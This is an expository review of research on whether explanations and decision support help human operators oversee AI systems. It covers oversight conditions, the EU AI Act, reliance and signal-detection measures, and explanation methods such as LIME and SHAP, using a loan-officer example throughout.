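# Whether explanations and other decision support help operators understand an AI system's decisions

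## What an operator has to know to oversee an AI system

Banks, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to recommend or make decisions about people, and they commonly appoint a person to check what the system does. That person is usually given some help, which may be reasons for each output, a confidence score, supporting evidence or a training course. Much of this help comes from explainable AI, the branch of computer science that develops ways to make a model's behaviour understandable. Psychologists and human-factors researchers have tested whether such help makes people better at judging AI outputs.

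Suppose an AI system recommends that a loan officer reject an application and gives three reasons: high debt relative to income, a short employment history, and two late payments in the past year. If the reasons are accurate, she knows which facts counted against the applicant. The reasons do not show how often the system rejects people who would have repaid, whether its developers trained it on many applicants like this one, or what happens to the file if she overrules the recommendation. The late payments may also be a clerical error at another bank, which the model could not have detected. She may know some of this from training or from years of lending.

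The bank's tool is a decision support system, which makes a recommendation and leaves the final decision to a person. Other systems decide by themselves while a person watches and can step in. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, warns against overstating the difference in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Police in Durham, England, began using a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision, but they frequently followed the score. One person can also have both roles, like the radiologist in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) who uses a diagnostic system, overrides it on a particular scan and reports the pattern of errors to the people who maintain it. Here, "operator" means anyone who uses or oversees an AI system and can accept, change or reject what it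 does. Decision support, in the broad sense, is whatever an organisation shows or teaches operators to help them judge an output, including the recommendation itself.

The officer's three reasons are a local explanation, an account of one output. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, such as how heavily it weighs income against credit history. It would fill some, but not all, of the gaps in her knowledge, because she could know exactly how the model weighs credit history and still not know for whom those weights give the wrong answer.

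### Four conditions of effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) gives the most developed account of what an operator needs. It takes the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and sets out four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably. The person must have an action available that would avert the risk (causal power), know that the risk is imminent and which action would avert it (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). On this account, oversight is effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

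The EDPS briefing describes real cases in which oversight failed on the three conditions other than knowledge. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, which left advisers with little causal power in practice. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, a failure of self-control in a job where it is easy to lose attention. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory have stopped wrong notices, but management rewarded volume, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

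Explanations are supposed to help an overseer meet the condition of epistemic access, which Sterz and colleagues define as having "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The left column below follows their list of what an overseer will typically need to know, and the other two columns apply it to the loan officer.

| What the operator needs to know | In the loan case | What the three reasons supply |
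|---|---|---|
| What the system is doing | It estimates the risk of default from the application and the credit file | Part of it: the factors that counted most for this applicant |
| What state the system is in | Whether it is working normally, or the economy has moved away from its training data | Nothing |
| Which risks and benefits are possible | Refusing a good borrower, lending to someone who cannot repay, disadvantaging a group | A hint at most, if one of the reasons looks improper |
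| Which means of influence exist | Overriding, asking for documents, referring the file upwards, reporting a fault | Nothing |
| What each intervention would cause | Whether an override releases the loan or only starts a second review | Nothing |
| Which of those effects is most desirable | How to weigh a wrongly refused loan against a default | Nothing |

Operators can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of their situation as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. Explanations provide only a small part of that knowledge. Of sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, Sterz and colleagues judge that fourteen affect epistemic access. Eleven help, including training, expertise in the subject, and time to think before seeing the system's answer. Three hinder: exhaustion, time pressure, and automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking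 and weighing information oneself. Explanation methods fall under just one of the eleven helpful factors, which also includes log files and what-if analyses.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions of moral responsibility. This is uncomfortable for the officer's employer, because if the model goes wrong for recent immigrants and she had no way of knowing it, she is not morally responsible for the bad refusal she let through, even though her name is on the file. Gaube and colleagues add that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are given the responsibility for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

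The weak point of the definition is the word "sufficient". If knowledge is sufficient when it lets the operator achieve her objectives, then it is close to a truism that operators with epistemic access (and the other three conditions) succeed, and the definition gives no way to tell whether a given officer has that access. Sterz and colleagues call the vagueness intentional, since overseeing a factory robot requires different things than overseeing an admissions tool. That is a fair defence, but it means that only observation can settle how much a particular explanation contributes. Gaube and colleagues, two of whom were in the 2024 group, now define effectiveness by its results, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm.

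A 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, adopted the four conditions, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. Four of the six members of the working group responsible had written the original paper, so this endorsement is not fully independent. The EDPS also adopted the conditions, but restated epistemic access as access to the information an operator needs to understand and evaluate the system's decisions. This is a much weaker requirement, because the officer can miss or misread information on her screen. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three steps in which the relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to detect it, and she has to interpret it correctly. Explanations can help with the first and third steps, but Gaube and colleagues caution that explainability does not guarantee meaningful understanding.

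### The legal demand

The EU's AI Act includes some of this knowledge in its requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

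A local explanation meets at most the requirement that the operator interpret the output correctly. Capacities and limitations are properties of the whole system, and the EDPS notes that explanation tools typically clarify routine decisions but may not reveal a model's limits in unusual cases. Sterz and colleagues also found that the article does not mention the system's input. In the loan case, the clerical error is in the input, so an officer could interpret the output perfectly and still miss it. Understanding is also hard to enforce, because a provider can hand over manuals and dashboards without the officer properly understanding the system's limits. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

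As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that lawmakers justified partly by delays in writing the technical standards, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety legislation in Annex I. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the Annex III uses, so the earlier date applies to the loan officer. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private bank that installs its credit model in the autumn of 2027 and leaves the design alone could therefore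 stay outside Article 14 indefinitely.

### From MYCIN to current methods

The idea that a program should explain its advice is about fifty years old. In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that chained together several hundred if-then rules to advise physicians on bacterial infections and antibiotics. When the program needed a piece of information, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion. These explanations were faithful, meaning that they reflected what had actually produced the output, because the program displayed the rules it had run. However, the rules did not always include the reasons for them. William Clancey, who tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching, pointed out in 1983 that one of them excluded tetracycline for children under eight without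 recording that the drug stains developing teeth. A reader could follow the rule but could not tell when breaking it would be justified. Machine learning then replaced hand-written rules with very large numbers of learned weights, which left no comparable rules to display, so researchers turned to methods that reconstruct an explanation after the fact. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output, and counterfactual explanations describe what changes to the input would have changed the decision. Language models can now also write out reasons for their own answers. The faithfulness of all these newer explanations has to be checked case by case.

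### What overseers asked for

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people who had just overseen an AI system what they wanted. Four groups of three, all with grading experience in computer science or psychology, oversaw a system that had marked student tests. Each group had twenty minutes for 82 answers, or about fifteen seconds an answer. In a second session, they designed a paper prototype of the interface they would have liked.

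The participants first graded the tests by hand and compared their results with the AI's, but they could not finish and became frustrated. They later preferred to check a subset, such as tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. This strategy requires knowing where the system is weak, which they did not know. Three of the four groups asked for confidence scores, and one participant wanted to "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in". Such scores help with this only if they are well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. Three groups wanted the interface to highlight the passages that had decided the mark, which is a local explanation. One group wanted accuracy figures and another wanted a statement of the general grading policy, both of which are global explanations.

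They also asked for things that no explanation of the AI would provide. They wanted to know what their own role was, since the layout of the test sheets had led some of them back into old marking habits, and two groups deliberately left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests. They wanted work that felt meaningful and contact with other overseers. One participant suspected that more information about the system would have made it easier to settle into the role of overseer. The sample was small and rather uniform, with twelve people aged 20 to 32. People can ask for support that does not improve their performance, and Faas and colleagues did not test whether any of the requested features would have helped participants find more grading errors.

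### From system to outcome

Overseeing an AI system involves several steps: the system produces an output, some method produces an explanation, the operator forms an understanding and makes a decision, and an outcome follows. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

An explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it misreports how the system reached its decision. Readers have trouble noticing this because they see only how plausible the explanation is, or how sensible it seems, and an unfaithful explanation can be highly plausible. A loan officer may accept an explanation that cites debt, employment and late payments because she would have given those reasons herself, regardless of what the model computed. She may also misunderstand a faithful explanation. For example, she may read "short employment history" as a sign of an unsteady worker when the model counts months since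 the last change of employer and a corporate merger has reset the count. One test of understanding is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the system's outputs.

An operator may understand an AI system well and still decide badly. She might accept a wrong output because forty files are waiting or her manager dislikes overrides (over-reliance), or she might reject a correct one (under-reliance). To decide well, she has to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, an ability called discrimination. Persuading her is different from improving her discrimination, because a fluent explanation can make her more willing to accept every output, including the wrong ones.

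Finally, her decision may be right but have no effect, because the refusal letter has already gone out. Over a year of files, she may make more mistaken overrides than correct ones, so the bank would have done better with the model alone. Most decision support is built in the hope of complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Good results do not show that an operator understood the system's decisions. A loan officer who accepts every recommendation will have an excellent record as long as the system is right, even if she understands none of its decisions. The bank may never discover her mistakes, because when it rejects an applicant, it does not find out whether he would have repaid the loan.

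## How understanding and reliance are measured

Researchers often measure understanding by asking people to rate their agreement with statements such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." These ratings are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence that people understand the system and even weaker evidence of how well they will use it.

### Self-reports

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked 65 online participants to judge from photographs whether fat made up more than a given share of a meal's nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer each time. The explanation was a list of recognised ingredients in one half of the session and four photographs of similar plates in the other. Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale),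 and most preferred the lists. They rated their understanding about the same for both. Yet when the recommendation was wrong, they gave the right answer 48 per cent of the time with the lists and 63 per cent with the photographs. Choosing between the explanations by trust or preference ratings would therefore have favoured the one with which people caught fewer errors.

Professional training does not make such ratings much more informative. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers told them the AI was 96 per cent accurate, but lowered its actual accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, then zero. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, while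 the participants' own accuracy dropped from 81 to 58 per cent. Afterwards, six of the 48 said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option. The two are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much participants said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it was 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people were following the right recommendations.

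### Simulation tests

A better test of understanding is simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output. In forward simulation, she sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. For example, the loan officer might read that the model rejected an applicant because of high debt, then predict its decision if the debt were a third lower. Forward simulation can overstate understanding, because an explanation that lists only an applicant's faults reveals the decision without showing how the model works.

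Accuracy on such a test means little by itself, because many outputs are easy to guess. Researchers therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation, and call the difference the simulatability gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this difference by the largest improvement that was possible:

Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

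If an explanation raises people's prediction accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the score is 0.30. A score of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it did not help, and a negative score means it misled people. Dividing by the possible gain makes easy and hard tests comparable, but it also magnifies noise when people already predict well. A rise from 0.96 to 0.97, which is one more correct prediction in a hundred, gives a score of 0.25.

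The result also depends on which changed inputs the researcher picks. Changing one feature at a time misses interactions between features, and random edits can produce patients or applicants who could not exist. Large changes bring in knowledge that the explanation didn't cover. For example, a language model's explanation of why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea might compare their weights. Its answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would still depend mostly on what it has stored about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues avoid these problems by pairing real records from the same dataset, such as two heart patients who differ in at most two features.

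A person can predict an AI system's output without knowing whether it is right. For oversight, simulation (predicting the system's output) is therefore a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for the decision people have to make.

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether the proxy gives the same results as the real task. They showed the same plates to 183 other participants, told them the true fat content, and asked what the AI would decide. These participants were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation, so the test did not reveal the fifteen-point gap in performance on wrong recommendations. Preferences also reversed, with 62 per cent of the predictors favouring the AI that showed similar plates. The researchers suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can skip it. When eleven people did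 the real task while thinking aloud, which also forces attention, eight preferred the similar plates, as most predictors had. The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. Because they studied only one task and one pair of explanations, their work shows that a proxy can mislead but not how often this happens.

### Following and overriding

The most direct measures of reliance count how often people follow correct advice and how often they override wrong advice. Low scores indicate under-reliance and over-reliance, respectively. However, these measures also count a person as following advice when that person would have made the same decision without it. For example, an officer who would have rejected an applicant anyway appears to follow a model that recommends rejection.

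Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking for two decisions. The participant first answers alone, then sees the advice, then answers again. Only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ enter the calculation, and in a yes-or-no task exactly one of the two must be right. This gives two ratios:

Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to correct advice / cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct

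Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept a correct answer / cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose the officer disagrees with the model on 50 files. The model is right on 30 of them, and she switches to its answer on 12, so her relative AI reliance is 0.40. She is right on the other 20 and keeps her own answer on 15, so her relative self-reliance is 0.75.

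Schemmer and colleagues had 199 participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half saw only the AI's verdict, and the rest also saw the words that had influenced it most. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 per cent, while relative self-reliance fell from 72 to 69 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. Trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so they alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that participants had not simply followed the AI more often, since self-reliance would then have fallen significantly as well. This conclusion is too strong, because their test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly eight points either way for the change in self-reliance. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a fall of about ten points, which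 would cancel the gain in AI reliance.

Either ratio can be misleading on its own. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the opposite pattern among 126 people classifying images, where explanations shown with confidence scores raised self-reliance and lowered reliance on correct advice. A researcher who looked only at over-reliance would count the image experiment as a success and the one with examples as a failure, while a researcher who looked only at under-reliance would conclude the opposite.

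The two-decision procedure may make participants more attentive than they would otherwise be, because they have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Operators at work often see the recommendation before they have formed a view. The ratios also leave out every case in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. If the officer and the model both treat a clerical error as a real late payment, neither ratio counts their mistake, even though an overseer is there to catch such mistakes.

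### Signal detection

An operator can override more errors because she has become better at recognising them, or because she now overrides more outputs of every kind. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose separating these two causes with signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity, or how well someone can detect errors, from response bias, or how readily she reports one given the evidence she perceives. They also apply the theory to unfair outputs, but there the researcher must first choose a standard of fairness to determine which outputs count as errors. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat monitoring, the part of oversight they connect with epistemic access, as signal detection.

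Sensitivity, which corresponds to what the first section called discrimination, has the symbol d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(rate of following right outputs) − z(rate of following wrong outputs)

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, a rate of 84 per cent becomes about 1, and a rate of 16 per cent becomes about −1. An operator who follows 84 per cent of right outputs and 16 per cent of wrong ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. An operator who follows right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whether she follows nearly all of them or almost none.

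The measure of response bias is the criterion, c:

c = −½ × [z(rate of following right outputs) + z(rate of following wrong outputs)]

A negative c means she leans towards following, and a positive c means she leans towards overriding. Some researchers count overriding as the response, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. A short test may contain only a few errors, so a rate of 0 or 100 per cent is easy to reach, and z is infinite at both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends adding one half to each count and one to each total. Someone who overrides all four wrong outputs then gets a rate of 4.5 out of 5.

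No single criterion is best everywhere. The same paper gives the standard rule for where a checker should draw the line, expressed as a ratio of likelihoods:

β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(value of leaving a right output alone + cost of a needless override) / (value of catching an error + cost of missing one)]

If the model is right in 80 of 100 cases and all four outcomes matter equally, β* is 4. The officer should then override only when what she sees in the file is at least four times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one. If catching and missing errors matter four times as much as the other two outcomes, β* falls to 1 and she should override more readily. A shift in the criterion can therefore improve her decisions without her understanding any more about the individual case.

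### Higher accuracy without better discrimination

Suppose that with an explanation, operators follow right outputs 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, and wrong outputs 50 per cent of the time instead of 40. The task has two possible answers, so an operator who overrides an output is right exactly when the output is wrong.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right outputs | 50% | 60% |
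| Follows wrong outputs | 40% | 50% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| Correct decisions per 100, if the AI is right in 80 | 52 | 58 |
| Correct decisions per 100, if the AI is right in 40 | 56 | 54 |

With the better AI, operators without the explanation follow 40 of the 80 right outputs and override 12 of the 20 wrong ones, making 52 correct decisions. With the explanation, they follow 48 and override 10, making 58. With the worse AI, operators without the explanation follow 20 of the 40 right outputs and override 36 of the 60 wrong ones, making 56 correct decisions. With the explanation, they follow 24 and override 30, making 54. The explanation makes operators more likely to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong, which increases correct decisions when the AI is right more than half the time. An evaluation of the better system alone would show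 a gain of six points, which could easily be mistaken for improved understanding.

The operators in this example also do worse than a blanket rule. Accepting everything from the better AI would give 80 correct decisions, and reversing everything from the worse one would give 60. (Equal rises in the two rates do not always leave d′ unchanged, because z stretches differences near the extremes. If the rates went from 80 and 70 per cent to 90 and 80, d′ would rise from 0.32 to 0.44.)

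In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right on 75 per cent of the listings. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, along with written explanations. Accuracy was 61.8 per cent in the first group and 66.9 per cent in the second, so both would have done better by accepting every verdict. The group with more support followed 77 per cent of right verdicts, compared with 68 per cent in the other group, but also 65 per cent of wrong ones, compared with 56 per cent. That gives a d′ of about 0.31 without the extra support and 0.38 with it, while the criterion moves from −0.31 to −0.56, towards accepting the AI's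 verdicts. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the richer displays did not help participants tell right verdicts from wrong ones. If participants had followed right and wrong verdicts at the same rates with an AI that was right 40 per cent of the time, the extra support would have lowered their accuracy from about 53 to 52 per cent.

The criterion can also shift while accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of sixteen words contained a particular theme, some working alone and others with AI recommendations. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The shift was largest when explanations and uncertainty cues came with the recommendation. In a forensic laboratory, a shift like this would mean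 more false matches and fewer missed ones. The d′ in this experiment measures how well people did the word task, not how well they judged the AI, so it is not the same measure as the d′ in the table.

### Substitutes for real operators

All of these measures need cases with a known right answer. The bank does not have one for the applicants it refuses, so it would have to test its officers on files prepared for the purpose. Most research also tests lay people instead of professionals like the officers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Most research of this kind also uses tasks with two possible answers, which fit the formulas better than they fit current AI systems. If an AI drafts a credit report that is mostly right,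 an officer can accept some parts and rewrite others instead of following or overriding the whole report, and may replace a faulty paragraph with another faulty one.

Lay participants are a particular problem when measuring the criterion, because the best criterion depends on the stakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* raises the possibility that non-experts in a simulated medical task weighed false positives and false negatives equally, whereas physicians typically do not. Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity (d′), but that their knowledge made no difference to the criterion. Experiments on lay people may therefore underestimate how well experts discriminate, but measure more accurately how recommendations sway them. This inference is tentative because Benk and Miller's participants were themselves lay people with varying knowledge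 of word puzzles.

Some researchers now use language models in place of people. Mayne and colleagues calculated Normalized Simulatability Gain from predictions made by five models. This costs less than a study with people and can show whether an explanation contains useful information, but a busy officer may not extract as much from the explanation as a language model can.

Models may also respond to explanations differently from people. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied five language models as overseers in their own right. The models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations that came with accounts of how another AI had supposedly checked its work. They caught at least 99 per cent of the planted errors, helped by always being shown the evidence against each one. More detailed accounts made some models more suspicious, and the most susceptible went from rejecting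 58 per cent of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent. The car buyers, by contrast, accepted more as the AI showed more of its reasoning. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a researcher who used the most susceptible model as a substitute for people could get even the direction of the effect wrong. A researcher who used either of the two Claude Opus models, which barely reacted to the added detail, might have found no effect.

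## Explanations by input features, counterfactuals and examples

The loan officer's three reasons are a feature attribution, an explanation that estimates how much each part of the input raised or lowered the output. Other tools would give her a counterfactual or examples of similar applications. Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning a separate program produces them after the model is trained, often using only the model's inputs and outputs. The exceptions come from models simple enough for a person to read directly.

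### LIME

A complicated model can behave simply near a single case, just as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which relies on this to explain one output at a time. LIME generates thousands of altered copies of the application, each with some features blanked out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a short linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The officer sees the formula's coefficients, usually as a bar chart of the few features that counted most for and against the applicant. With text, LIME deletes words, and with photographs it greys out patches.

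Formally, LIME looks for the formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)]

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model, x is the application, and G is the family of simple formulas available to LIME. Each z is an altered copy of x, z′ lists the features still present in it, and π_x(z) is its weight, which shrinks with distance from x. L therefore measures how badly the formula imitates the model near x. Ω penalizes complexity, and in the standard version it rules out any formula with more than a set number of features. Whoever installs LIME has to choose that number and how quickly the weights shrink.

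Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose workings they knew, each using at most ten features for any one case. LIME identified more than 90 per cent of the features that had affected the models' decisions.

### Shapley values

SHAP, the other widely used attribution method, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among members who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team. The winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and a baseline, the score the model gives on average. Each feature receives its Shapley value:

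φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

F is the set of all features, S is any group of them that leaves out feature i, and f(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The last bracket is how much also knowing feature i changes the expected score. The fraction in front turns the sum into an average over every order in which the features could become known.

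Suppose a credit score depends only on income and debt. The score is 50 when neither is known (the baseline), 70 when only income is known, 40 when only debt is known, and 65 when both are known. If income is added first, it raises the score by 20 points and debt then lowers it by 5. If debt is added first, it lowers the score by 10 and income then raises it by 25. Averaging the two orders gives +22.5 for income and −7.5 for debt, which sum to the 15 points between the baseline and the applicant's score.

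Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers sum exactly to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more.

The officer cannot tell from these figures whether 65 is the right score. If the applicant invented his income, it still gets +22.5. She also cannot tell what would change the score. The −7.5 comes from comparing his debt with not knowing his debt, and leaving the debt out altogether would give 70. Neither figure shows what the model would do if he had half the debt, or none. If the bank lends at 72, she therefore cannot assume that clearing the debt would add back 7.5 points and qualify him for the loan.

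The number of scores needed also grows quickly, from four for two features to more than a million for twenty. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known. In practice SHAP estimates the values, often by assuming that the features are independent.

### Counterfactuals, examples and saliency maps

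A counterfactual shows a change to the input that would change the model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) generate one by sampling altered versions of the input, keeping those that flip the model's answer, and picking the one with the fewest edits. They then show the edits one at a time, with the model's leaning after each. A loan officer might learn that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's debt had been 9,000 instead of 12,000. Many other changes might also have flipped the answer, and some, such as being ten years older, are no use to the applicant. A change that flips the answer may also not affect the real risk of default. Anchors, by contrast, are short rules, such as "income above 60,000 and no late payments", under which the model nearly always gives the same answer whatever the other features are.

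Example-based methods show the operator other cases alongside the current one. In Hase and Bansal's version, a neural network converts each input into a point in an abstract space and compares it with a few dozen stored prototypes. The network assigns the input to the class of the nearest prototype, so the example shown on the screen determines the output. Influence functions estimate which training cases most affected how the model handled the current case. With both methods, the operator has to work out how the cases are alike.

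For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that influenced the output. The simplest kind shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages these maps over several noisy copies of the image to remove speckle. A saliency map shows where the model is sensitive but not what it detects there, so a bright patch over a lung could mean that the model is responding to the tissue or to a label printed on top of it. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes, so the user has to think of the right concept first.

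Models that people can read don't need a second program to explain them. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each fixed number with a curve, so the effect of age, for example, can rise until 50 and then fall. A person can inspect the curves one by one.

### What people can predict

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs (simulatability). Thirty-two undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics predicted how neural networks would classify film reviews (positive or negative) and census records (income above or below $50,000). They first made predictions without explanations, then studied explanations from one of five methods and predicted again. The models had misclassified half of the cases, so guessing the true answer did not help.

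LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, from about 71 per cent. Prototypes raised it by 10 points when people had to predict the effect of a change to an input they had just seen. No other improvement was statistically significant, even when four kinds of explanation were combined. Both results are uncertain, because their margins of error were about nine points and the analysis made twenty comparisons, of which one would be expected to look significant by chance.

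Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, studied three small language models that answered questions about a passage of text. An attribution method identified the part of the passage that had most influenced an answer, and a larger language model used this to predict the small model's answer to another question about the same passage. Naming the most influential sentence improved the predictions by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word changed them by at most one point in either direction. When another language model rewrote the top evidence as fluent prose, predictions improved by about two points.

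Single words do badly as explanations partly because words can matter in combination. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a fact-checking model for which the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, a link that separate scores for each word cannot express. Hong and Roth's result suggests that attributions on text did poorly in 2020 partly because of the size of the highlighted unit. However, the reader in their study was a machine, and the gains did not carry over reliably when they trained a smaller model on the same explanations.

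*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles, found no significant difference in people's task performance between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

People are also poor judges of what they have learned from explanations. Hase and Bansal's participants rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer, but their ratings did not predict whether they would get the next question right. The combined explanations were among the highest rated. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works until they have to show it. Their participants had no technical background and read additive local explanations, the kind that SHAP produces. The participants'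 sense of understanding fell when it was examined. This does not prove that they had misunderstood, because a hard test can also lower the confidence of people who do understand. But Chromik and colleagues suggest a likely cause of the illusion. Such systems explain one output at a time and leave users to work out the general behaviour themselves, so an officer who has read many explanations may mistake knowing those outputs for knowing the model.

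### Whether explanations expose faults

In LIME's best-known success, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model before seeing LIME highlight the snowy background, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

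LIME also exposed a fault that ordinary testing had missed. A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was 94 per cent accurate on its test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. On web pages about the same subjects, it was 57 per cent accurate. A cleaned-up version scored lower on the original test (89 per cent) but higher on the web pages (69 per cent). Online workers who compared explanations of the two versions were good at choosing the better one.

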